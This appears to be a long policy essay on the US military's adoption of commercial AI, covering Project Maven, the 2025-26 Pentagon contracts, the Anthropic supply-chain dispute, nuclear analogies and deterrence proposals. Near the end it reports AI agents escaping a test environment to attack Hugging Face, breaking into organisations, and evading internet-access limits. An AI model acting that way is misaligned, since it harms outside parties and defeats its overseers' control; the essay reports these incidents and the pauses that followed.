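In April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, set up a small Pentagon team to bring commercial AI into the armed forces. American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The team's first project, Maven, used image-recognition software of the kind that had won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Contractors trained it to pick out 38 types of object, such as vehicles and people, so analysts could skip empty footage. Google was one of the contractors and helped the Pentagon use its open-source machine-learning tools.

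Maven adapted civilian technology for military use, and it depended on engineers who had never expected to do military work. Most Google employees did not know about the contract until early 2018. Thousands then signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel it and to promise that Google would never build warfare technology. About a dozen resigned. Google answered that the software only flagged images for people to review. The signatories replied that the military, once it had the software, could easily use it to help choose targets. Managers told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, though leaked emails showed that the sales team hoped for as much as $250 million a year.

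In June 2018 Google announced that it would let the contract lapse the following year, and it published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons. It said it would still work with the armed forces in areas including cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

Maven continued after Google withdrew. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over much of the work and now sells a system developed from it, the Maven Smart System, which helps commanders follow a battle and identify targets. The American armed forces and NATO use it. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* reports that Poland signed a five-year contract for it on 27 November 2026, at an estimated cost of $300 million.

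### How the pledges changed

Google kept its weapons pledge until February 2025. OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, had loosened its own rules a year earlier.

| | Old wording | New wording | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" use | No using the service to harm people or to "develop or use weapons" | Clearer rules, and room for national security work such as cyber defence |
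| Google, February 2025 | No weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" | Human oversight, and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" | Democracies should lead in a global competition over AI |

OpenAI's change looked small because its policy still banned weapons. The company said it was already working with DARPA on tools to protect widely used software, and that it was unclear whether the old ban on "military" use covered this work. In December 2024 it went further and agreed to work with Anduril, an arms company, on systems that detect and stop hostile drones. OpenAI described this as defensive work. Without a ban on all military use, it could decide case by case what counted as a weapon.

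Google gave a reason close to the argument for racing. Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, wrote that a global competition for AI leadership was under way and that democracies should lead it. Google also had a commercial reason, because its rivals had already entered the defence market, and a company in that position has good reason to cite democracy instead. In November 2024, Meta opened its models to American defence agencies, and Anthropic agreed to supply its Claude models to them through Palantir and Amazon.

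### The contracts of 2025

On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI (CDAO, 2025). Each contract was worth up to $200 million over two years. The companies were to build prototypes of AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own.

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website where its staff could use a commercial chatbot for unclassified work. It started with Google's Gemini, and ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were available by the end of August 2026. More than 1.3 million people in the department had used the site by May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026).

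The Intercept, a news site, sued for records of the 2025 contracts and obtained over 400 pages, many heavily redacted. According to its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the Pentagon could give the companies test data and briefings on its missions and threats. The companies would comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, join its simulated crises and forecast the dangers of future models. Google was also to brief officials on how America's adversaries used AI.

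Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Intercept that the companies' forecasts so far had little evidence behind them. She said the companies tended to emphasise risks that suited them, including a supposed AI arms race. Officials who buy a new technology need advice from its builders, but relying on interested parties is risky, as the Air Force's high estimates of Soviet missiles had shown.

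The most disputed passage concerned refusals. AI companies train their models to decline some requests, such as instructions for making a bomb. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that an expanded version of OpenAI's contract called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that the wording came from an early Pentagon draft, that the company had rejected it and that the final contract did not include it. The Pentagon also denied that the two had agreed to the wording.

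The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nobody had marked the document as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that it was the signed version, then hours later told the reporters to disregard the confirmation. Biddle also found a separate page, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, agreeing to an expanded contract with the same version number. The records therefore don't settle what OpenAI signed, but OpenAI's own account confirms that the Pentagon asked for the clause. (The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright in a separate case.)

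The request may have had an ordinary purpose, since a bomb-disposal unit needs a model that will discuss explosives. Anthropic itself had advertised in June 2025 that its government models refused less often when handling classified material. The clause matters more if a company relies on refusals to enforce its limits on surveillance or weapons.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

Anthropic's contracts limited how the military could use Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute developed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon let it use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills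 without a human deciding that it should. While those limits were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked the company to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put similar wording into all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing.

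The Pentagon argued that the law and elected leaders, not a supplier's terms of service, should decide how the armed forces fight. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said that in December 2025 Anthropic had proposed that officers call the company for permission if they needed an exception. An officer in the middle of an operation might not have time to call. Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that commanders cannot plan with confidence if a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

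Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision. He also argued that lawmakers had written the existing surveillance rules before AI made it possible to watch so many people at once. For example, American agencies can buy location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant. A few analysts could once use these records to follow only a few people, but an AI system might combine them to follow millions. A contract for all lawful uses could allow this, but Anthropic's exception would forbid it.

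In the disagreement over weapons, Anthropic wanted a limit that the law did not impose. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. Anthropic also had few ways to enforce a limit, because it could not see the Pentagon's requests to Claude or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct companies to supply the country's defence.

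Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to replace them. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and declared that no company doing business with the armed forces could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designations followed in early March. Congress had created the power to apply this label in 2010 out of concern about attacks on military computer systems, and the government normally uses it against companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

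### What the other companies did

On 27 February, the same day as Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI reached a deal to put its models on classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". According to an amendment that The Intercept obtained, OpenAI would place its engineers with military units, including combat commands.

OpenAI said it had kept three limits of its own: no domestic mass surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. But its published weapons clause applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control, so the limit would change if the Pentagon changed its policy. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the contract mostly "safety theater". The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* reports that legal experts also questioned how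 much the limits meant without explicit exceptions.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) lists them as SpaceX (which had taken over xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The companies agreed to "lawful operational use". Some had served the armed forces for years, but Nvidia and the start-up Reflection were new to classified work. Both make models that anyone can download and adapt, and Michael wanted these as an American alternative to similar Chinese models.

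That week hundreds of Google employees asked Pichai to refuse classified work. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026), they argued that because the work would be secret, harmful uses could occur without their knowledge. Secrecy also weakens later protest, since employees cannot object to uses they don't know about. In 2018 thousands had signed a protest and Google had withdrawn, but this time it went ahead within days.

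The Pentagon was more flexible with some of these companies than it had publicly been with Anthropic. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) quotes a person familiar with one agreement as saying that it called for human oversight when AI systems act on their own and for respect for constitutional rights. Michael told CNBC that such guardrails were negotiable. If the Pentagon could accept wording like this, its dispute with Anthropic was less about whether to have limits than about who would interpret them.

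Replacing Claude took longer than signing new suppliers. A Pentagon memo of 5 March gave officials 180 days to replace it, until 1 September. According to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Michael said on 10 September that the move was about 90 per cent complete and that he expected to finish by the end of the month. In the meantime, the armed forces reportedly used Claude in the war with Iran, including to identify targets. The phase-out period allowed this, but this use suggests that commanders did not fear sabotage.

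Michael said users of the Maven system preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than either. One official told Vincent that they could do in 20 minutes at home, with a private Claude subscription, what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, which could not run agents or connect to email. They did not compare the models.

### Two courts disagree

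Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked. But she found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, which violated the First Amendment, and that they had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

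Michael had justified the label in a four-page memo warning that a hostile company might tamper with its model during a war. In court the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The California court also noted that Michael emailed Amodei about the contract on 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Months after calling the company a threat, officials were still discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws.

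The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one on 25 September. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's summary, the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory change it through updates. They also cited tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had since fixed the problem, and rejected Anthropic's argument that the law required the secretary to find malicious intent. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

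The majority's technical argument applies to many companies besides Anthropic, including OpenAI and Google, which also train the models they sell to the Pentagon and could change the next version. Anthropic differed because it insisted on limits and officials distrusted it, so the ruling gives other suppliers a reason to avoid quarrels with the government. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer be sure what makes a supplier a risk.

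Together the rulings removed the government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott but left Anthropic barred from defence procurement. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

Two days later Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) quotes him complaining that the company would not allow its software to be used for battlefield management or weapons development, which defence suppliers need. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two exceptions in the court record. He also said the Pentagon was not using Claude for war or supply-chain work.

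### How much the money matters

The 2025 contracts were small for most of the companies that won them. Each had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, an average of at most $100 million a year. The table compares that amount with each company's revenue at about the time of the award. The revenue figures for Anthropic and OpenAI are annualised (recent sales projected over a full year).

| Company | Yearly revenue | Contract's yearly maximum as a share |
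|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Google's parent | $350 billion (2024) | 0.03% |
| OpenAI | About $10 billion (June 2025) | 1% |
| Anthropic | Over $5 billion (August 2025) | Under 2% |
| xAI | Reportedly about $500 million (expected for 2025) | About 20% |

Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic had grown several times over by late 2026, so the same contracts would now be an even smaller share of it. A contract's ceiling is also a poor guide to what the Pentagon pays. It initially committed only about $2 million to OpenAI, and it did not disclose the value of the May 2026 agreements. Military money is smaller still compared with the industry's capital spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $400 billion in 2025, mostly on data centres and their equipment. The four Pentagon contracts together could bring in at most $400 million a year, or 0.1 per cent of that amount.

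The Pentagon can no longer direct the field by funding it, as ARPA could in the 1960s. Of the four companies, only xAI had an obvious financial reason to value the contract itself.

### Other ways to apply pressure

Hegseth's boycott threatened far more money than the contract was worth. Many of Anthropic's customers also sell to the armed forces, and he told them to choose between the two. Anthropic told the California court that it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars in 2026 alone. Even $2 billion would be twenty times the contract's yearly maximum. Anthropic was seeking an injunction and so had reason to estimate high, but more than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the label, which suggests that the threat was real.

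The government can also use its regulatory power as leverage. In February it threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude, and it controls approvals that other AI companies want, such as Nvidia's licences to export chips to China. The eight companies had all seen what happened to Anthropic when they signed, but there is no public evidence that any of them signed because of such a threat.

Access is harder to value. Classified work gives a company briefings on military problems, a large group of users and a chance to influence the Pentagon's AI policy. These might be worth more to the company than the payments, particularly if it expects the government to regulate AI or become a much larger customer.

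### Does refusing only help a rival?

If a rival is ready to do the same work on the military's terms, a company that refuses loses the business without preventing the use it objects to. Palantir's takeover of Maven and OpenAI's deal of 27 February fit this pattern. A company that expects to be replaced may choose to stay and negotiate whatever limits it can. This is a race over terms, in which companies accept more risk because they fear that a competitor will.

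However, Anthropic's refusal does not seem to have caused its rivals to give way. Hegseth had already said on 24 February that other suppliers had raised no such concerns, and the Pentagon had been working with OpenAI, Google and xAI since the previous summer. The dispute may have hurried OpenAI, as Altman's remark suggests, but the company would probably have reached some form of agreement anyway.

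Anthropic also had some support from within rival companies. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, as did four technology trade associations. Altman asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company. Companies competing for a contract can still share an interest in stopping the government from punishing a supplier for its terms.

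Anthropic had some bargaining power because the Pentagon took about seven months to replace it. Michael later said that depending on a single model had been a mistake. The Pentagon now has several suppliers on its classified networks and can replace any one of them more easily, so a refusal by a single company is less effective.

A joint refusal could have had more effect. If all four companies with 2025 contracts had insisted on Anthropic's two exceptions, Hegseth could not have told Amodei that he had many other vendors. The companies faced something like the stag hunt described earlier, since a company willing to insist on the exceptions alongside the others would lose business by doing so alone. But competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree on the terms they offer a customer, and Hegseth could still have tried to use the Defense Production Act.

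A company with a large civilian market, it turned out, could afford to refuse the Pentagon. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. That was about 400 times the ceiling of its Pentagon contract, and one supply-chain label was still in force at the time. But Judge Lin had suspended the wider boycott within a month, so investors were not valuing a company that defence contractors were barred from dealing with.

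## 2023 to 2026: proposals to treat AI like the atomic bomb

By 2024 private companies were building the most advanced AI with their own money, and the Pentagon was a small customer. Some advisers in Washington wanted the government to lead AI development, as it had led the atomic bomb project starting in 1942. Others used the same history to argue for deterrence, inspection or restraint.

### A Manhattan Project for general AI

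The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress on trade and security. In its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 members approved, the first of 32 recommendations was for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission used "AGI" to mean systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what most writers call superintelligence.

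The commission wanted private companies, rather than the government, to build the system. It proposed multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating for the supplies they need. DX is the highest priority rating in American defence procurement, so suppliers must fill DX orders before all others.

Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised Palantir's chief executive, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. But the commission named no Chinese project with the same goal in its recommendation, and China's official policy the following year still favoured applying AI over racing to AGI.

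In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) objected that such a project would provoke China into attacking it before it succeeded. They imagined a desert compound that satellites could easily see, staffed largely by Chinese nationals because so many of the best researchers are Chinese. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety. The other two had defense ties: Eric Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a data company that sold to the Pentagon.

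The wartime project avoided this problem because Germany never learned how much the Americans were doing. Every rival would know the goal of the commission's proposed Manhattan Project from the start.

A Manhattan Project for AI would also add less government money than its name suggests. If it matched the original project's peak share of GDP, it would now cost roughly $120 billion a year. That is less than a third of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent on capital investment in 2025, much of it for AI.

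### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science. His *Executive Order 14363* (2025) said America was in "a race for global technology dominance" in AI and called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

The programme has little in common with the commission's proposal. The Energy Department, which inherited the wartime laboratories, is to join their supercomputers and scientific data into one platform. AI agents would use it to test hypotheses, run simulations and direct robotic laboratories. Trump gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. The department aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and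 engineering within a decade.

Trump attached no new money to the order. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that after a year about 15 agencies had committed over $5 billion, and companies had promised $2.5 billion, partly in computing time and access to their models. The total is about 0.025 per cent of one year's GDP, compared with about 0.75 per cent for the whole Manhattan Project. Both houses of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft included about $468 million for work related to Genesis. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, said that funding limited its impact. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that he disputed claims that his office was diverting other research money to the mission.

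The comparison with the bomb fails because Genesis differs from the Manhattan Project in purpose as well as scale. Groves had to deliver one product and beat an enemy. Gil calls Genesis a decade-long endeavour, and its first-year total was 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). For Genesis, the Manhattan Project seems to have served more as an argument for urgency than as a plan.

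### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors draw a different lesson from the nuclear age and model their proposal on mutual assured destruction. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, neither could hope to win a nuclear war. Under the proposed AI equivalent, "mutual assured AI malfunction", any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect rivals to disable its project.

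*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that rivals would have a reason to act against the state leading in AI, because that state would endanger everyone if it lost control of its system and could dominate the others if it kept control. A rival would begin with spying. It could then use insiders or hackers to secretly spoil a training run, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre.

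Data centres would be difficult to defend. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground one would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still reach it. They conclude that this form of deterrence already exists, but that states should make it safer by stating in advance what they would attack and by building data centres far from cities. They compare this to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable.

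The proposal relies on a much less certain signal than nuclear deterrence, in which a government retaliates after a nuclear explosion has shown that it was attacked. A government has to sabotage an AI project before the project succeeds, so it must guess what the project will produce. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival's superintelligence would do a government 100 units of harm and that attacking the project would do it 20, including the risk of war. If an attack is sure to work, it is worthwhile if there is more than a 20 per cent chance that the project is a real bid for dominance. At that threshold, four out of five attacks would hit projects that were not bids for dominance.

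Past governments have also been reluctant to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it did not, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. Beijing may doubt that Washington would bomb a data centre over a model that does not yet exist, given that Washington did not attack a much weaker state to stop a weapon it could clearly identify.

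Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher David Abecassis on what would have to change for the scheme to meet the conditions for deterrence. They also warn that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Seth Baum and colleagues made an opposing proposal in 2022, according to Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). They suggested that threats to retaliate for attacks on AI infrastructure could help rival AI powers coexist in relative peace. The two ideas weaken each other, because a threat of sabotage does not deter anyone if the saboteur expects retaliation.

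### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind racing to build superintelligence are reasons not to race. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

On those assumptions, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack it. The United States could avoid this only if China did not understand what was at stake, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it could win. In the first case, the United States would have no reason to race. Secrecy is unlikely because such a project needs huge data centres. If China thought it could win, the race would be so close that nobody would have time for precautions. Better security could stop China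 from keeping up by stealing the work, but that would give it more reason to attack.

The same assumptions make the system harder to control. A decisive advantage requires a very sudden leap, because gradual improvement would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. But a sudden leap also leaves little time to develop ways of controlling the result. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast the risks that officials might accept in such a race with the limit reportedly set by Arthur Compton, a leading Manhattan Project physicist, who said a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere was the most he would accept before the first bomb test.

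Katzke and Futerman also warn that a machine able to overpower foreign armies would let the few people who controlled it overpower their own country's institutions. An American victory might therefore end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

They conclude that the contest is a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt described earlier, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects the other to hold back. They give values of 10 to each state if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, their text implies 2 for the racer and 0 for the other. (Their table, read in the usual order, reverses these two values.) If state B holds back with probability p, restraint is worth 10p to state A and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is better when p is above one ninth. With these values, even quite poor verification could be enough to make restraint the better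 choice.

The result depends heavily on the numbers, as two invented variations show.

| Assumption | Both hold back | A races alone | Both race | B races alone | How sure A must be that B holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman's values | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |
| Losing is a disaster | 10 | 2 | 1 | −100 | 93% |
| Losing and racing are both disasters | 10 | 2 | −90 | −100 | 56% |

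Many supporters of a race have the second row in mind. Katzke and Futerman would choose something like the third, because they think a race could itself destroy both states. The argument therefore depends on whether leaders think a race would be nearly as bad as losing one.

They also give an example in which a government would choose to race. It thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. If it regards both outcomes as equally bad, it will go ahead. To hold back, it would need some way to lower the chance that China builds one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that it would, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a halt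 and nobody has a reliable way to check that a rival has stopped.

### How far the analogy holds

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that most acknowledge large differences between the technologies, but she concludes that the comparison is still useful. It supplies ideas such as deterrence for thinking about rivalry and helps identify policies that are likely to fail. It also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, since governments seriously considered international ownership of uranium in 1946.

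This conclusion partly reflects how she chose the works. She left out those that discussed the comparison but didn't engage enough with a nuclear case or made no recommendations for AI, so her sample favours people who had already found the comparison useful. Her standard is also hard to fail, because she counts a nuclear policy as a lesson whether or not it would work for AI. A stricter test is whether AI has the features that made nuclear control possible.

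| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips, though anyone can copy a finished model |
| Ownership | Governments from the start | Mostly private companies |
| Sign of success | A test explosion that rivals can detect | Gradual gains, some of them unpublished |
| Main use | Weapons, with power as a largely separate use | Many civilian and military uses of the same model |

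The comparison between AI and the atomic bomb is strongest on scarce inputs. Few companies can make advanced chips, as few countries could enrich uranium. But a thief who steals a model's weights, the file of connection strengths that training produces, can make any number of copies, whereas the amount of plutonium stolen limits how many bombs a thief can build. Running many copies of a model still takes many chips, so controlling chips could limit how widely a stolen model was used, but wouldn't stop someone from having it.

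Congress could give one commission all the country's bomb material in 1946 because the government already owned the plants that made it. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, warn that companies competing for an advantage may undervalue national interests. But private companies are also subject to licences, lawsuits and inspections at home, so nuclear power stations may be a better precedent for them than the bomb. Several of the works Hatz reviewed propose requiring AI developers, like reactor operators, to show that certain risks are below a set limit. This would be harder for AI developers, because engineers can calculate how a cooling pump might fail but not yet how a large model will behave in every situation.

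The comparison between AI and the atomic bomb is weakest when it comes to detecting tests. Fermi and Rabi's 1949 proposal and the 1963 test ban both relied on explosions that each side could detect from abroad. AI has no equivalent event. A company can train a much better model without any change that a foreign satellite could detect, and people may disagree for months about how much better it is.

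Governments can ban nuclear bombs and keep their nuclear power stations, but a ban on AI would also take away its many civilian uses. Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general would probably fail because its military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart. They think a treaty on superintelligence alone could work, since a project to build it would need the largest data centres and no economy would yet depend on the result. That is harder to believe now, because companies that hope to build superintelligence sell earlier models to millions of customers and use the same data centres for both kinds of work.

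### What an inspection agency could check

In 2023, three leaders of OpenAI, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. Such a body could check companies' records of computing power much as the IAEA checks governments' records of nuclear material.

In an invented example, a company declares a data centre with 100,000 chips that ran for 90 days, or 9 million chip-days. Its records show 4 million chip-days spent on training a new model and 3 million on serving customers. Inspectors could count the chips, check the electricity bills and ask how the other 2 million were used. They could also look for undeclared sites, since a large data centre uses a lot of power and is hard to hide from satellites.

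But inspectors would find it hard to confirm what the declared 7 million chips had been used for. The same chip can answer customers' questions one day and train a model the next, and the company's own software records which it did. Inspectors also could not find every copy of a model's weights or account for everything researchers know. Better methods would let a company train the same model with fewer chips, so any limit on computing power would slowly become less effective. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that such methods, or training spread across many small sites, would make a treaty harder to enforce.

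Judging whether an AI model is dangerous would be harder still. Fujimoto and Benz give an example from the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The banned SS-20 looked the same from the outside as the permitted SS-25, so experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons their different warheads gave off. Both sides could accept a physical measurement. Researchers can test an AI model and try to trace how it reaches its answers, but no method yet gives proof that all experts would accept.

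Inspections can also expose secrets. An inspector who checks that a data centre is not training a banned model may learn which military systems it runs, or how a company builds its products. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that found this conflict between verification and secrecy to be the main obstacle to arms control. As a partial solution, Katzke and Futerman propose keeping military computing away from sites that train the largest models. Mauricio Baker, whose 2023 study Hatz reviewed, was more optimistic. He thought AI could become about as easy to verify as some nuclear weapons have been, if governments focused on chips and developed verification methods early.

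Like the IAEA, even a perfect inspector could only report a violation. Agreements can also lapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

### Secrecy in AI companies

AI companies once published most of their methods. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in a 2017 paper. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical report that gave no details of the model's size, training data or computing power. The company cited competition and safety as its reasons.

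Competition alone would have been enough to make AI companies keep their methods secret. A method that cuts the cost of training by a tenth is worth a great deal to a company that spends billions on it, and a rival can copy the method within weeks of reading about it. This is ordinary trade secrecy, which companies drop when it no longer benefits them. The Atomic Energy Act imposed nuclear secrecy on everybody, whether or not they benefited, and no such law covers the design of AI models.

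Companies also restrict access to models that are good at breaking into computers. In September 2026 OpenAI released a version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests, and said only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities. The motive is closer to Leo Szilard's when he asked physicists in 1939 not to publish. But Szilard wanted to keep knowledge from spreading, while OpenAI limits the use of a product it advertises. The restriction helps only until someone else offers a similar model without it. A company also gains from being known for a model too powerful to release.

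Classification covers what the armed forces do with AI. The public does not know which tasks the eight companies on the Pentagon's classified networks perform, or which data they use. Genesis includes both open and secret work. Trump asked the Energy Department to report its scientific publications and to vet everyone who uses the platform. Outside partners must follow classification and export rules. As with the naval systems of the 1980s, officials mostly keep the data and uses secret, while the companies own the methods.

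The motives differ from those of 1946, but some of the effects are similar. General Groves overestimated how long the American monopoly would last partly because his critics could not see his evidence. Outsiders have much the same difficulty judging a company's claims about safety or its lead over China. Secrecy may also delay rivals for less time than its supporters hope. Ord concluded from the spying at Los Alamos that even security as strict as the laboratory's would let key ideas about AI leak, leaving the leading team little time to work on safety before rivals caught up.

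### Attempts to slow down in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts this behaviour from a team with a close rival.

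Accidents then led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some training, which the promise had not done. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment during a test of hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, stopped external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

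On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models until it was confident in new safeguards. A week later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its limits.

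OpenAI showed that a leading company can stop important work while its rivals carry on. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the September incident, and Google announced its new Gemini model on 30 September. OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to stop, since a model that attacks other companies is hard to sell and could lead to lawsuits. The pauses are good evidence that fear of accidents can outweigh fear of losing for a few weeks, but they are little evidence about whether companies can agree to go slower for years.

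Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such an agreement on 12 September in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Employees made a similar appeal in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei wanted independent evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Altman agreed with the aim and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and noted that Meta had delayed one of its own models for safety reasons.

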